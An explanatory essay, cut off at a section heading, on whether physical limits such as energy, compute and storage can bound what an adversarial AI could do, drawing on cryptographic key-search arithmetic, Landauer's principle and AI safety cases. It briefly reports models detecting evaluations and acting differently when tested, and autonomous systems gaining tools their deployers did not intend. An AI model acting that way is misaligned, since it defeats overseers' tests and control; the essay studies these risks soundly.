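# Physical resource limits as grounds for predicting what an adversarial AI can do

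## How a resource limit becomes a prediction

A resource limit is a ceiling on what someone can do, set by how much energy, material, machinery, computing power or communication capacity they have. Analysts use these limits to predict what opponents will be unable to do. Inspectors count a country's nuclear material to estimate how soon it could build a weapon, and cryptographers choose keys so long that no attacker would have enough computing power to try them all. More recently, researchers have applied the same reasoning to adversarial AI, meaning an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users would oppose. Such a system might plan far better than people do, but it would still need electricity, chips and some way of moving physical objects. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers AI well beyond human ability, describes such a system as "neither all-knowing nor all-powerful"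 and lists among its limits the speed of light, the energy needed for computation and the time it takes to build things.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute", short for computational resources, to mean the chips, software and data centres needed to develop and run AI. Analysts measure compute in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. They determine how it responds to an input, and anyone who copies them onto suitable hardware can run the model. A threat model is a stated list of what an attacker wants, knows, has and can do. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for writing internet standards, uses threat models to identify the threats that concern designers and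 to rule others explicitly out of scope, since nearly every system is vulnerable to an attacker with enough dedication and resources.

### The argument and its four conditions

The inference from a limit to a forecast has three premises:

1. The adversary holds at most an amount H of some resource.
2. Every route to the outcome, meaning every way of bringing it about, needs at least an amount N of that resource.
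3. H stays below N for the whole period in question.

It follows that the outcome will not occur in that period. The logic is valid, so any dispute has to be about the premises, and these are true only under four conditions:

- **Holdings are known.** The forecaster has a reliable upper bound on what the adversary has or can use now.
- **The requirement has a firm floor.** N is the least that any method could get by on, which may be far below what people usually spend.
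- **Every route is covered.** The adversary cannot reach the same outcome with a different resource that the forecaster left out.
- **Holdings cannot grow enough in the time considered.** The adversary cannot make, buy, borrow or steal its way from H to N before the period ends.

Each condition can fail without the others, as the example of a siege shows. Suppose an army surrounds a town and learns that the town has 100 tonnes of grain and eats one tonne a day. The army predicts that the town cannot hold out for 120 days, because its holdings are 100 tonnes and the requirement is 120.

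If the townspeople go on half rations, 120 days take only 60 tonnes, because one tonne a day was their usual consumption, not the minimum they needed. If smugglers bring in 200 kilograms a night, they add to the town's holdings, so the store shrinks by only 0.8 tonnes a day and lasts 125 days. If a merchant has 30 tonnes in a cellar that the army's spies missed, the town lasts 130 days, because the army miscounted the holdings. Finally, the garrison might slaughter 200 horses and get 150 kilograms of meat from each. That also adds 30 tonnes, but the spies had seen the horses and had not thought of them as food, so the army's list of routes was incomplete.

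Small errors can also add up. A ration cut of a tenth, a hidden store of 10 tonnes, or 100 kilograms of smuggled grain a night would not be enough on its own for the town to last 120 days, but all three together would let it last about 137. A more careful besieger would work out the smallest ration on which people can survive, allow generously for hidden stores, smuggling and horses, and announce a much later date with much more confidence.

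Arguments about AI often omit this step. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, records one speaker's case that runaway AI is physically impossible because it would have to commandeer more resources and energy than the Earth has. The case depends almost entirely on the claim that every route to a runaway scenario needs resources on that scale, and the recorded reasoning includes no support for that claim. The argument would not apply to an AI that could do its damage with far less.

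### Physical, engineering and inventory limits

A physical limit is a bound that follows from a law of nature. No design can exceed it, provided that the assumptions of the law apply. This makes it useful for forecasting, because it also holds for technology nobody has invented yet. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derived bounds on any computer from the speed of light, the quantum scale and the gravitational constant, without guessing how people will build computers in a hundred years. Forecasters also don't need to guess how intelligent the opponent is. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that is still bound by physical law, and point out that its limits also apply to anything less intelligent.

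Physical limits tend to be very loose. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that Lloyd's bounds would allow another 150 years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, while industry estimates at the time were 10 to 20 years. A limit that high rules out almost nothing that a forecaster would want to rule out. A reader of the forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* made the same complaint, saying that it showed fairly convincingly that limits exist but established very little about how fast an AI could improve within them.

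The assumptions behind a physical limit need checking too. Markov discusses an example from chip manufacturing. The Abbe diffraction limit is the smallest spot to which light of a given wavelength can be focused. For the 193-nanometre lasers that print circuits on chips, the formula gives a minimum feature size of about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used those lasers for the chip generations labelled 45, 22 and 14 nanometres. The law of optics still held, but they changed the illumination and the masks so that a pattern that no longer resembled the intended image still printed correctly.

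That case is close to an engineering limit, a bound set by the best known designs, which better designs can move. Markov finds that engineers often get round such limits, but his survey also includes forecasters who relied too much on ingenuity. The semiconductor industry's roadmap once predicted 10-gigahertz processors for the 45-nanometre generation, but the actual processors ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Intel abandoned a 4-gigahertz project in 2004 because the chip produced too much heat for ordinary cooling. The record therefore does not support treating every engineering limit as temporary, and it gives no general rule for predicting which ones will last.

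An inventory limit comes from how much of something exists or how much of it the adversary has, like the town's 100 tonnes. Inventory limits are usually much tighter than physical ones, which makes them more useful for forecasts over months or a few years. Production and acquisition can change them, so they are always given with a date. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar limit for AI. It compares the compute that existing infrastructure can support with the compute that a given capability requires, and calls the gap physical headroom. Power supplies, cooling and data centres expand only as fast as people can build them, so hardware may limit an AI long before the laws of physics do.

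The siege involves all three kinds of limit. The physical limit is that human bodies need energy from food. The engineering limit is the smallest ration on which the town's cooks know how to keep people alive. The inventory limit is the amount of grain in the store.

### What a large margin can and cannot do

The margin is the ratio of requirement to holdings, N/H. People usually give large margins in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The besiegers had a margin of 1.2, which almost any mistake could wipe out.

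A large margin makes up for rough measurement. If the true holdings might be up to *a* times the estimate, and the true requirement might be smaller than the estimate by up to a factor of *b*, the prediction holds as long as the estimated requirement is more than *a* × *b* times the estimated holdings. For example, if an act seems to need a million times what the adversary holds, but the estimate of holdings is ten times too low and the estimate of the requirement is a hundred times too high, the adversary still has only a thousandth of what it needs.

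Even when holdings grow, a margin takes time to close. If holdings double every *d* years, a margin of *m* lasts for *d* × log₂(*m*) years, so a thousandfold shortfall takes about ten doublings to close. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses, purely for illustration, a hundredfold increase in compute alongside physical capacity that grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. With continuous compounding and no headroom at the start, capacity would take about 18 years to close that gap. If capacity doubled every six months, it would take a little over three years.

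Missing a route is a different sort of error, because the forecaster calculates the margin only for the routes on the list. A missing route has its own requirement, which may be unrelated to N. Trying every possible key of a modern cipher may take far more computation than an attacker has, but an attacker who breaks into the recipient's computer and reads the message there doesn't need the key, so a longer key would not help. Rescorla and Korver therefore state explicitly that the usual internet threat model assumes the computers at either end have not been compromised.

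Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this point in terms of probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument has a flaw. A calculation of risk supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it comes out at one in a billion, that the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. A bigger margin shrinks the first term further and makes practically no difference to the sum. One in a thousand is not an especially gloomy guess for the chance of a flaw, either: the paper cites a statistical model on which between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical articles would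 face retraction if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do.

In two of the historical cases that Ord and colleagues describe, experts left out a source of energy. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected lithium-7's contribution. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, supplies additional heat, and the true age is more than a hundred times his upper figure. More precise temperature measurements would not have corrected his error. Ord and colleagues say it helps to have a second argument that would still hold if the first one failed. For resource forecasts, that might be a limit on a separate resource that the adversary also needs. It is harder to say whether anyone can list every route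 open to an opponent more intelligent than they are.

### Choice and reach

A resource limit rules out some acts by an opponent, but predicting which of the remaining acts the opponent will choose takes another kind of evidence. An army besieging a town may be able to show that the town cannot feed itself past a certain day, but the governor decides whether to surrender on day 40 or attempt a breakout on day 60.

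Military intelligence officers argued over this distinction for decades. Kehm, in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, an essay from the 1950s that the CIA later declassified, recounts how American doctrine changed after the First World War. Officers had previously tried to infer the enemy's mission and deduce his moves from it. The new "capabilities doctrine" required them to report what the enemy could do, and required commanders to test each of their own options against all of those capabilities. One instructor supported the change with the example of the German general von Kluck, who had changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, drew a parallel between this doctrine and game theory, and judged the doctrine conservative.

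Kehm still wanted to consider intentions, which he thought could be studied objectively and often set events in motion. But he held that officers could measure physical facts more precisely, and that deception was a real danger. He also insisted that an estimate should cover the capabilities the enemy will have when the action takes place, which may be well after the date of the estimate. This is the military version of the condition on growth. Occasionally the enemy has so few options that its capabilities also determine what it will do. At Falaise in 1944, the German forces could no longer disengage, so the only capability they had left was to stay and fight.

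### Why forecasters look for limits that do not depend on motives

The case for starting from reach is, if anything, stronger for AI, because evidence about motives usually comes from tests, and models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how test results can then mislead in both directions: a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that during one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model voiced such suspicions too often for the results to be reliable.

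Developers have therefore looked for arguments that hold regardless of the model's goals. In a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, an argument of this kind is called an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives its core claim as the system not being capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". *Safety Cases* (2024) lists the premises, including that the testers are about as good as the AI at thinking up harmful strategies. That premise serves the same purpose as the condition that every route is covered.

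Most inability arguments so far rely on a model's lack of skill, which has been a poor basis for them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. The case rests partly on the claim that the agent lacks the stealth and self-knowledge to sabotage code deliberately, and the paper anticipates that any future version would drop this claim. A resource limit instead concerns the means available to a model, such as electricity. A model does not get more electricity just by becoming more skilful, although it may find ways to need less or to obtain more.

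An AI's resources can also change, sometimes because people give it more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that operators may expand a system's role after deployment, so its initial restrictions are incomplete evidence of its later ones. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says that a highly autonomous system could gain access to tools and services that its deployer did not intend it to have. A forecast for such a system needs evidence about how fast its resources can grow, as well as a count of what it has now.

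## Energy: the least that a computation can cost

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that certain steps of a computation require. Cryptographers have long used that minimum to argue that nobody will ever try every key of a good cipher. Writers on AI have applied it to the harder question of how far machines could outdo people before reaching physical limits.

### Landauer's principle

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. For each bit it erases, the heat is at least

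E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule covers about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Resetting a bit releases heat because of the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after a computer resets it to 0 it has only one. Under the second law, the total number of possible states of the computer and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain states by taking in heat. Ordinary logic routinely discards information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and a circuit that keeps only the output has no record of which.

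An attacker on Earth can't save energy by refrigerating a computer, even though the bound is lower at lower temperatures. The refrigerator has to pump the heat out into warm surroundings. Perlner and Liu (2017) point out in *Thermodynamic Analysis of Classical and Quantum Search Algorithms* that this multiplies the energy needed by the ratio of the two temperatures, which cancels the saving.

The more important assumption is that the computer erases information. A reversible gate erases nothing, because its inputs can be worked out from its outputs, so Landauer's bound does not apply to it. For example, a gate might return the first of two bits unchanged, together with a bit that records whether the two differed. Perlner and Liu, who work on cryptography at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe two ways to build a computer out of reversible gates. A "ballistic" computer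 would run like frictionless billiard balls and could in principle use no energy, but small errors would ruin any long computation. A "Brownian" computer lets random thermal motion carry the computation backwards and forwards, and adds a small push of energy ε at each gate, which makes a forward step e^(ε/kT) times as likely as a backward one. A weaker push uses less energy, possibly far less than kT, but the computation then moves forward more slowly.

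The minimum energy per operation on a reversible machine therefore depends on how long the operator is willing to wait. Nobody uses reversible computing on a commercial scale. Perlner and Liu remarked that even bitcoin miners, whose work seems well suited to it, still used ordinary irreversible chips.

### Counting through every key

A cipher with an n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible keys. An attacker with no better method has to go through them, which requires at least a counter that changes one bit at each step. Multiplying the number of changes by Landauer's minimum energy for each one gives a lower bound on the energy the search needs.

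For a 256-bit key, the count has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ steps, which at room temperature takes 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the count would use its entire output for some 10²² years. An attacker would on average find the key halfway through, but half that energy is still far more than any attacker could supply.

Counting through every 128-bit key would take at least 9.8 × 10¹⁷ joules, or about 270 terawatt-hours (TWh). That minimum is less than 1% of the world's annual electricity production, which *Measuring cryptographic strength in liters of boiling water* gives as around 30,000 TWh. A large country could supply that much. Landauer's principle alone therefore does not rule out trying every 128-bit key, although doing so is far out of reach in practice.

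Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography*, made the best-known version of this calculation. He assumed an ideal computer in space at 3.2 kelvin, his figure for the temperature of the universe, that used kT of energy for each bit it set or cleared. A year of the Sun's output would then be enough to run a 187-bit counter through all its values, and 32 years' output would be enough for 192 bits. The energy of a typical supernova, leaving out the neutrinos, would be enough for 219 bits. By the same arithmetic, a 256-bit counter would need about 50 billion supernovae. Moving the computer from a warm room to deep space lowers the minimum energy per bit by a factor of about 94, so the same energy could search keys less than seven bits longer.

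Schneier concluded that no computer made of matter and taking up space will ever be able to try every 256-bit key. His calculation assumes a minimum energy for each step, which a reversible computer would not have to use. His numbers therefore depend on the technology of the devices, although he wrote that they have nothing to do with it.

In *Universal security*, Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé started instead from a computation that had actually been done. In 2009 a team factored a 768-bit number of the kind used in RSA encryption. The work took roughly a year on 2,000 processor cores and, by Thomé's estimate, half a million kilowatt-hours, enough to bring two Olympic swimming pools to the boil. Lenstra and colleagues judged this to be as hard as trying every key of a 66-bit cipher. Each further bit doubles the work, so they could express the strength of any cipher as the volume of water that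 the energy needed to break it could boil. For an 80-bit key, that is a day's rain in the Netherlands, and for a 114-bit key, it is all the water on Earth. Breaking a 128-bit key would take about 16,000 times as much energy as breaking a 114-bit key.

| Key length | Floor for a bare count at room temperature | Cost on the boiling-water scale | What that energy would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 bits | 0.1 joules | 9 × 10¹¹ joules | Boil an Olympic pool |
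| 90 bits | 4 × 10⁶ joules | 3 × 10¹⁹ joules | Boil Lake Geneva |
| 114 bits | 6 × 10¹³ joules | 5 × 10²⁶ joules | Boil all the water on Earth |
| 128 bits | 1 × 10¹⁸ joules | 8 × 10³⁰ joules | Match about six hours of the Sun's output |
| 256 bits | 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules | 3 × 10⁶⁹ joules | Match the mass-energy of the observable universe |

The two columns of joules differ by about 13 orders of magnitude in every row. At 128 bits, the smaller figure equals a few days of the world's electricity, and the larger equals more than 70 billion years of it. The larger figure is based on 2013 engineering, so better hardware can reduce it.

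Some of the gap would be hard to remove, because an attacker has to test each key as well as count it. Perlner and Liu estimate that one test takes about three million gates. If each gate used only Landauer's minimum energy, searching 128-bit keys would take about 27,000 years of world electricity production. The gates needed for testing account for roughly half of the 13 orders of magnitude, and the rest comes from real hardware using far more than the minimum energy for each operation. The three million figure is for one known circuit, though, and someone may design a smaller one.

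### Reversible and quantum searches

Schneier's calculation leaves out reversible and quantum computers, and the key-search argument must hold for both. A quantum computer could run Grover's algorithm, which finds one item among N in about √N steps, or about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit key. People often summarise this by saying that a quantum computer halves the length of a key.

The summary leaves out time. The steps of Grover's algorithm must run one after another, so splitting the search among M machines shortens it only by a factor of √M. A single machine doing a trillion steps a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to find a 256-bit key. To finish within one year, the attacker would need about 10³⁸ such machines.

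Perlner and Liu worked out the energy as well. For an ideal, reversible quantum computer they found that the cost of a search grows roughly as

E ≈ ħgdN/t

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, N the number of keys, t the time allowed, g the number of gates needed to test one key, and d the length of the longest chain of gates in that test. With their estimates of three million for g and 100,000 for d, finding a 256-bit key within a year would take about 10⁴⁷ joules, or ten trillion years of the Sun's output. So the forecast for 256-bit keys holds even without Landauer's principle. This is the kind of second argument that Ord and colleagues recommended.

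For a 128-bit key, the same formula gives about 100 kilowatt-hours, a few days' electricity for a household. No such machine exists, and the figure excludes error correction, refrigeration and the cost of the hardware. Perlner and Liu thought that near-future error correction might multiply the number of gates by 10⁸ and the length of the chain by 1,000. Together, those factors would raise the energy needed to nearly 10,000 TWh, a third of the world's annual electricity, excluding cooling.

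They also found, to their surprise, that a classical computer could in principle match Grover's algorithm on energy. Thermal noise would move the computer at random from key to key, and it would use energy only to set up its memory and record the answer. Searching 128-bit keys this way within a year at room temperature would take about 10³² bits of memory. That memory would cost about 10²¹ dollars at their assumed price of $100 a terabyte, so the attacker would be limited by hardware instead of energy.

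Perlner and Liu estimated that near-future quantum computers would let an attacker search about 16 times as many keys as a classical machine with the same energy. In the scenario most favourable to the quantum computer, where its technology becomes perfect and ordinary memory stays as expensive as it was in 2017, the factor is 2⁴⁶. Even then, a 192-bit key would be as hard for a quantum attacker to find as a 146-bit key is for a classical one. They concluded that moving from 128-bit to 192-bit keys is probably enough and that doubling the key length is probably unnecessary.

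### From joules to AI

Landauer's principle also limits how much arithmetic an AI can do with a given amount of electricity. The clearest attempt to estimate this limit is *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published as a rough note for discussion.

At room temperature, one joule allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least eight bits, which the note rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought put the hardware of the time at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, and more if reversible computing turns out to be practical.

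Present chip technology would reach its efficiency limit much sooner. For that limit, Forethought relied on *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all current chips. Ho and colleagues started from Landauer's minimum and raised it by one to two orders of magnitude, because a transistor running at that minimum cannot store a bit reliably. They put the least energy per switch at between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the number of switches in a 4-bit operation at between 30 and 3,000. They then added the energy needed to charge the wires that carry signals around the chip, which has probably become the largest part of the total. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule.

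Ho and colleagues compared this with NVIDIA's H100, then a leading AI chip, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Assuming that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, they estimated that efficiency could improve 207-fold. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. The estimate covers only irreversible, digital chips that separate memory from processing, and the researchers say that it stops applying if the industry moves to another kind.

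Chips have improved since then. NVIDIA gives specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs, the generation that followed Blackwell. At peak it would do 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations a second when training models, which is 1.4 × 10¹³ per joule. It would do 2 × 10¹³ per joule when running them, and 7 × 10¹² per joule for 8-bit operations. These figures are based on the power of the whole site, about 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, so they are not directly comparable with figures for a single chip. By this measure, efficiency would still have to improve by a factor of 200 to 350 to reach the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, and by about 6.6 orders of magnitude to reach Forethought's ceiling. Neither limit will constrain chips soon. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of leading AI chips has historically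 doubled every two years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 15 years, and 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 43.

Operations per joule can also be a poor guide to useful work per joule. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that the Rubin platform did more than ten times as much work per watt as the previous generation on a benchmark for AI agents, far more than operations per joule usually improve in one or two years. Landauer's principle does not determine how many operations a task requires, so an AI that finds a way to do the same task with a tenth of the operations in effect has ten times as much energy.

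Forethought also tried to estimate how much room there is for gains of that kind. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. It took 10²⁴ FLOP as the amount of computation in a human lifetime of learning and assumed that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. It also assumed that one of the model's operations is about as useful as one of the brain's. On those assumptions, training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought then added another four to ten orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably did not find the best possible learning algorithm. The resulting range is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

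Its estimate for chip production starts from AI's share of world electricity, which it put at 0.1% to 0.3%. That share might grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth might multiply the economy's energy supply by 3,000. Together these give about five orders of magnitude of growth. Capturing all the Sun's output would add nine more.

Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by 12 orders of magnitude from software alone, by a total of 18 with better chips, 23 with more chips powered from Earth, and 32 with the whole output of the Sun. Some of these numbers are less certain than others. The ceiling on chip efficiency comes from a law of nature plus a guess about erasures per operation. The software estimate, the largest item for an AI confined to Earth, comes from a comparison with the brain that Forethought calls rough. Forethought also set aside regulation and other human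 constraints, and warned that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit. The total therefore describes how much physics might permit, and is almost no help in predicting what anyone will achieve by a given date.

### The dispute over the brain

A few years earlier, Jacob Cannell had used the same physics to argue that AI has much less room than this. He disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who held that an AI could very quickly improve itself far beyond human ability, partly because evolution had left the brain grossly inefficient. Cannell replied that the brain is close to the best that any practical 10-watt computer could be, and that chips are approaching the same limit. If so, little hardware improvement would remain by the time an AI reached human level. He thought the brain's efficiency also weakened the case for huge gains in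 software, because evolution had optimised its learning algorithms over the same period as its components.

*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a forum thread from 2023, includes Cannell's summary of the physics. He wrote that computers consist of parts that cannot shrink below a few nanometres, and that fast, reliable computing uses a substantial multiple of Landauer's minimum energy. A wire is in effect a row of tiny computers, each passing a bit to the next, so an ordinary wire uses a similar amount of energy for every nanometre or so of its length. He accepted that reversible computers are possible in theory, but argued that they would be bulky, slow and very sensitive to noise, because they cannot clear errors by erasing them at each step.

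One commenter in the thread pointed out that a single signal across a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, which the cells then have to pump back. The commenter could not see how such a system could be within even three orders of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit. He said that it also stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts it with experience, and that doing this in analogue form at useful precision takes many charged particles. The commenter replied that this still did not explain why the brain needed a 10,000-fold redundancy.

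The objections to his account of wires were more damaging. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which announced the outcome, quotes a reply from Steven Byrnes, one of the four winners. Byrnes considered a wire 100 micrometres long, with the voltage at one end rising over a tenth of a nanosecond. Electrical signals travel so fast that the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. Because the parts of the wire are never in different states, there is no row of separate bits to copy, and so no copying for which Landauer's principle would set a minimum energy.

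Another entry reproduced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* tested the claim on a commercial coaxial cable. By the manufacturer's figures, a one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz loses about 0.91 watts as heat over 100 metres of the cable. Standard information theory gives the cable a capacity of 160 billion bits a second, so each bit loses about 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre. Cannell's supposed minimum was around 10 femtojoules, more than 150 times as much. Wires on chips do use between 10 and 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, but the entry attributed this to engineering constraints rather than to a physical limit, as Cannell had.

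The contest's organiser was at first sympathetic to Cannell's ideas and gave a talk on them. He ended up "much more skeptical" and thought the model of wires was probably invalid, but he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. His verdict does not settle the physics, because he described himself as a layman and awarded the prizes for new and substantial arguments. The cable calculation is strong evidence by itself, because anyone can check it.

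Other critics doubted that the physics mattered. One participant in the prize thread argued that even if an AI as capable as a person needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage. If a brain uses 10 watts, the AI would use 10 kilowatts, which costs a dollar an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The participant added that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them. Figures from Ho and colleagues support this view. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it at full power for five years cost about $3,000.

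Cannell largely agreed about GPUs. But he replied that energy matters a lot for robots, and that the world's total power production, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would support only 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. That limit might be important for an AI economy, but it is weak reassurance about an adversary, since 250 million tireless workers of human ability would be a larger force than any army.

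The dispute also mixed up energy per operation with total energy supply. Energy per operation limits how many operations an AI can do with a given supply, but not how large that supply can be. A brain's supply is limited by what its body can eat, while a data centre can draw 100 megawatts, ten million times as much as a brain. Even if brains were perfectly efficient, a much less efficient machine could do more computation by being much bigger.

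### Why the forecast is firm for long keys and loose for AI

The defender decides how much energy a search through every key requires, because the length of the key determines the number of keys. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user, so the defender can choose a margin large enough to cover any plausible error in estimating the attacker's resources. If the search would take trillions of times the energy the Sun gives off in a year, the defender doesn't need to know how many power stations the attacker has. The weak point is the assumption that the attacker has no other route, such as finding a flaw in the cipher or stealing the key.

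This kind of forecast applies to an AI as much as to anyone else, however intelligent the AI is. A 100-megawatt data centre uses 3.2 × 10¹⁵ joules in a year, which at Landauer's limit is enough to take a 119-bit counter through all its values. An AI running there on irreversible chips would need at least about 300 times as much electricity to count through every 128-bit key in that time.

Nobody knows the minimum number of operations needed for most of the acts that people fear from an AI, such as planning a cyberattack or deceiving an official. At NVIDIA's stated 8-bit efficiency, the same data centre could do about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, which is 20,000 times Forethought's figure for a human lifetime of learning. At the physical limit, it could do about 10³⁵. Both ceilings are far too high to rule out such acts. People have planned wars, frauds and coups with brains that run on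 about 10 watts, so the planning cannot require more energy than a small group of people use in thinking.

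## Computing power: how estimates of what an attack needs have fallen

The energy argument for long keys applies only to an attacker who has no better method than trying every key. Codebreakers usually look for a method with fewer steps, so cryptographers estimate how much computation the best known method takes and compare that with what an attacker could run. These estimates can fall suddenly, without any change in hardware, when someone finds a more efficient method.

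### How cryptographers describe a limited attacker

Cryptographers define security through a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds a secret key. The challenger answers certain requests, such as encrypting messages that the attacker chooses. The attacker wins by doing something that should be impossible without the key, such as forging a signature. A statement of concrete security is a claim that, for specific values of *t*, *m*, *q* and ε, no attacker who takes at most *t* steps, uses at most *m* bits of memory and makes at most *q* requests wins with a probability above ε.

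The probability of success has to be included because any attacker can guess. An attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ keys of an ideal 128-bit cipher has a 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of finding the right one, about one in 280 trillion. When an attack only has to choose between two answers, a guess is right half the time. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each attack of that kind 20 times in *CryptanalysisBench*, a test of how well language models break ciphers, and counted it as a success only if it was right at least 17 times. Guessing would achieve that about once in a thousand attempts.

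The other quantities can matter more than the number of steps, though people often cite only the steps, saying that a cipher has 128 bits of security if the best attack takes about 2¹²⁸ of them. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds with a 128-bit key, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer rounds. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, describes a 2013 attack on seven rounds that takes 2⁹⁹ steps but also needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under a single key. A billion machines, each encrypting a billion blocks a second, would take 1.3 million years to produce those encryptions.

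The best published attack on full AES takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, about a quarter of the steps needed to try every key. Nobody has proved that an attack needs that many steps, or even 2⁴⁰. A general proof that ciphers of this kind are hard to break would also settle the P versus NP problem, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Almost every cipher in use therefore has no proven minimum for the computation needed to break it, so forecasters have to rely on the record of people trying to lower the best known figure.

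### Two ciphers with a proven floor

The one-time pad is an exception. The sender combines the message, bit by bit, with a random string of the same length, called the pad, and never uses that string again. For any intercepted text, each possible message of that length corresponds to exactly one pad, so the attacker learns nothing about the message except its length. Claude Shannon, who published the proof in 1949, also showed that perfect secrecy always requires a key at least as long as the message, which is why few people use the one-time pad.

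Unlimited computing power does not help against a one-time pad, but the proof of this holds only if the pad is random and never reused. In the early 1940s a Soviet agency printed duplicate pad pages, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

In 1992 Ueli Maurer proposed a cipher whose security depends on the attacker having limited memory. A source broadcasts random bits so fast that nobody can store them all. The sender and receiver use a short shared key to choose which bits to read, then combine those bits into a pad. If each bit of the pad depends on 100 positions in the stream and the attacker has stored half the stream, the probability that the attacker holds all 100 is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Maurer's proof covered attackers who store individual bits, and later proofs extended it to those who store any summary of the stream.

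Under this arrangement, an attacker who buys more storage after the broadcast gains nothing, because the stream is gone. But the users still have to know how much storage the attacker has during the broadcast. A source sending 100 gigabits a second for a day produces about 1,080 terabytes. At the $100 a terabyte that Perlner and Liu assumed, storing all of it would cost $108,000, which any government could afford. So proving that an attack needs a minimum amount of storage is not enough if the attacker can easily buy more than the defender assumed.

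### Factoring since 1977

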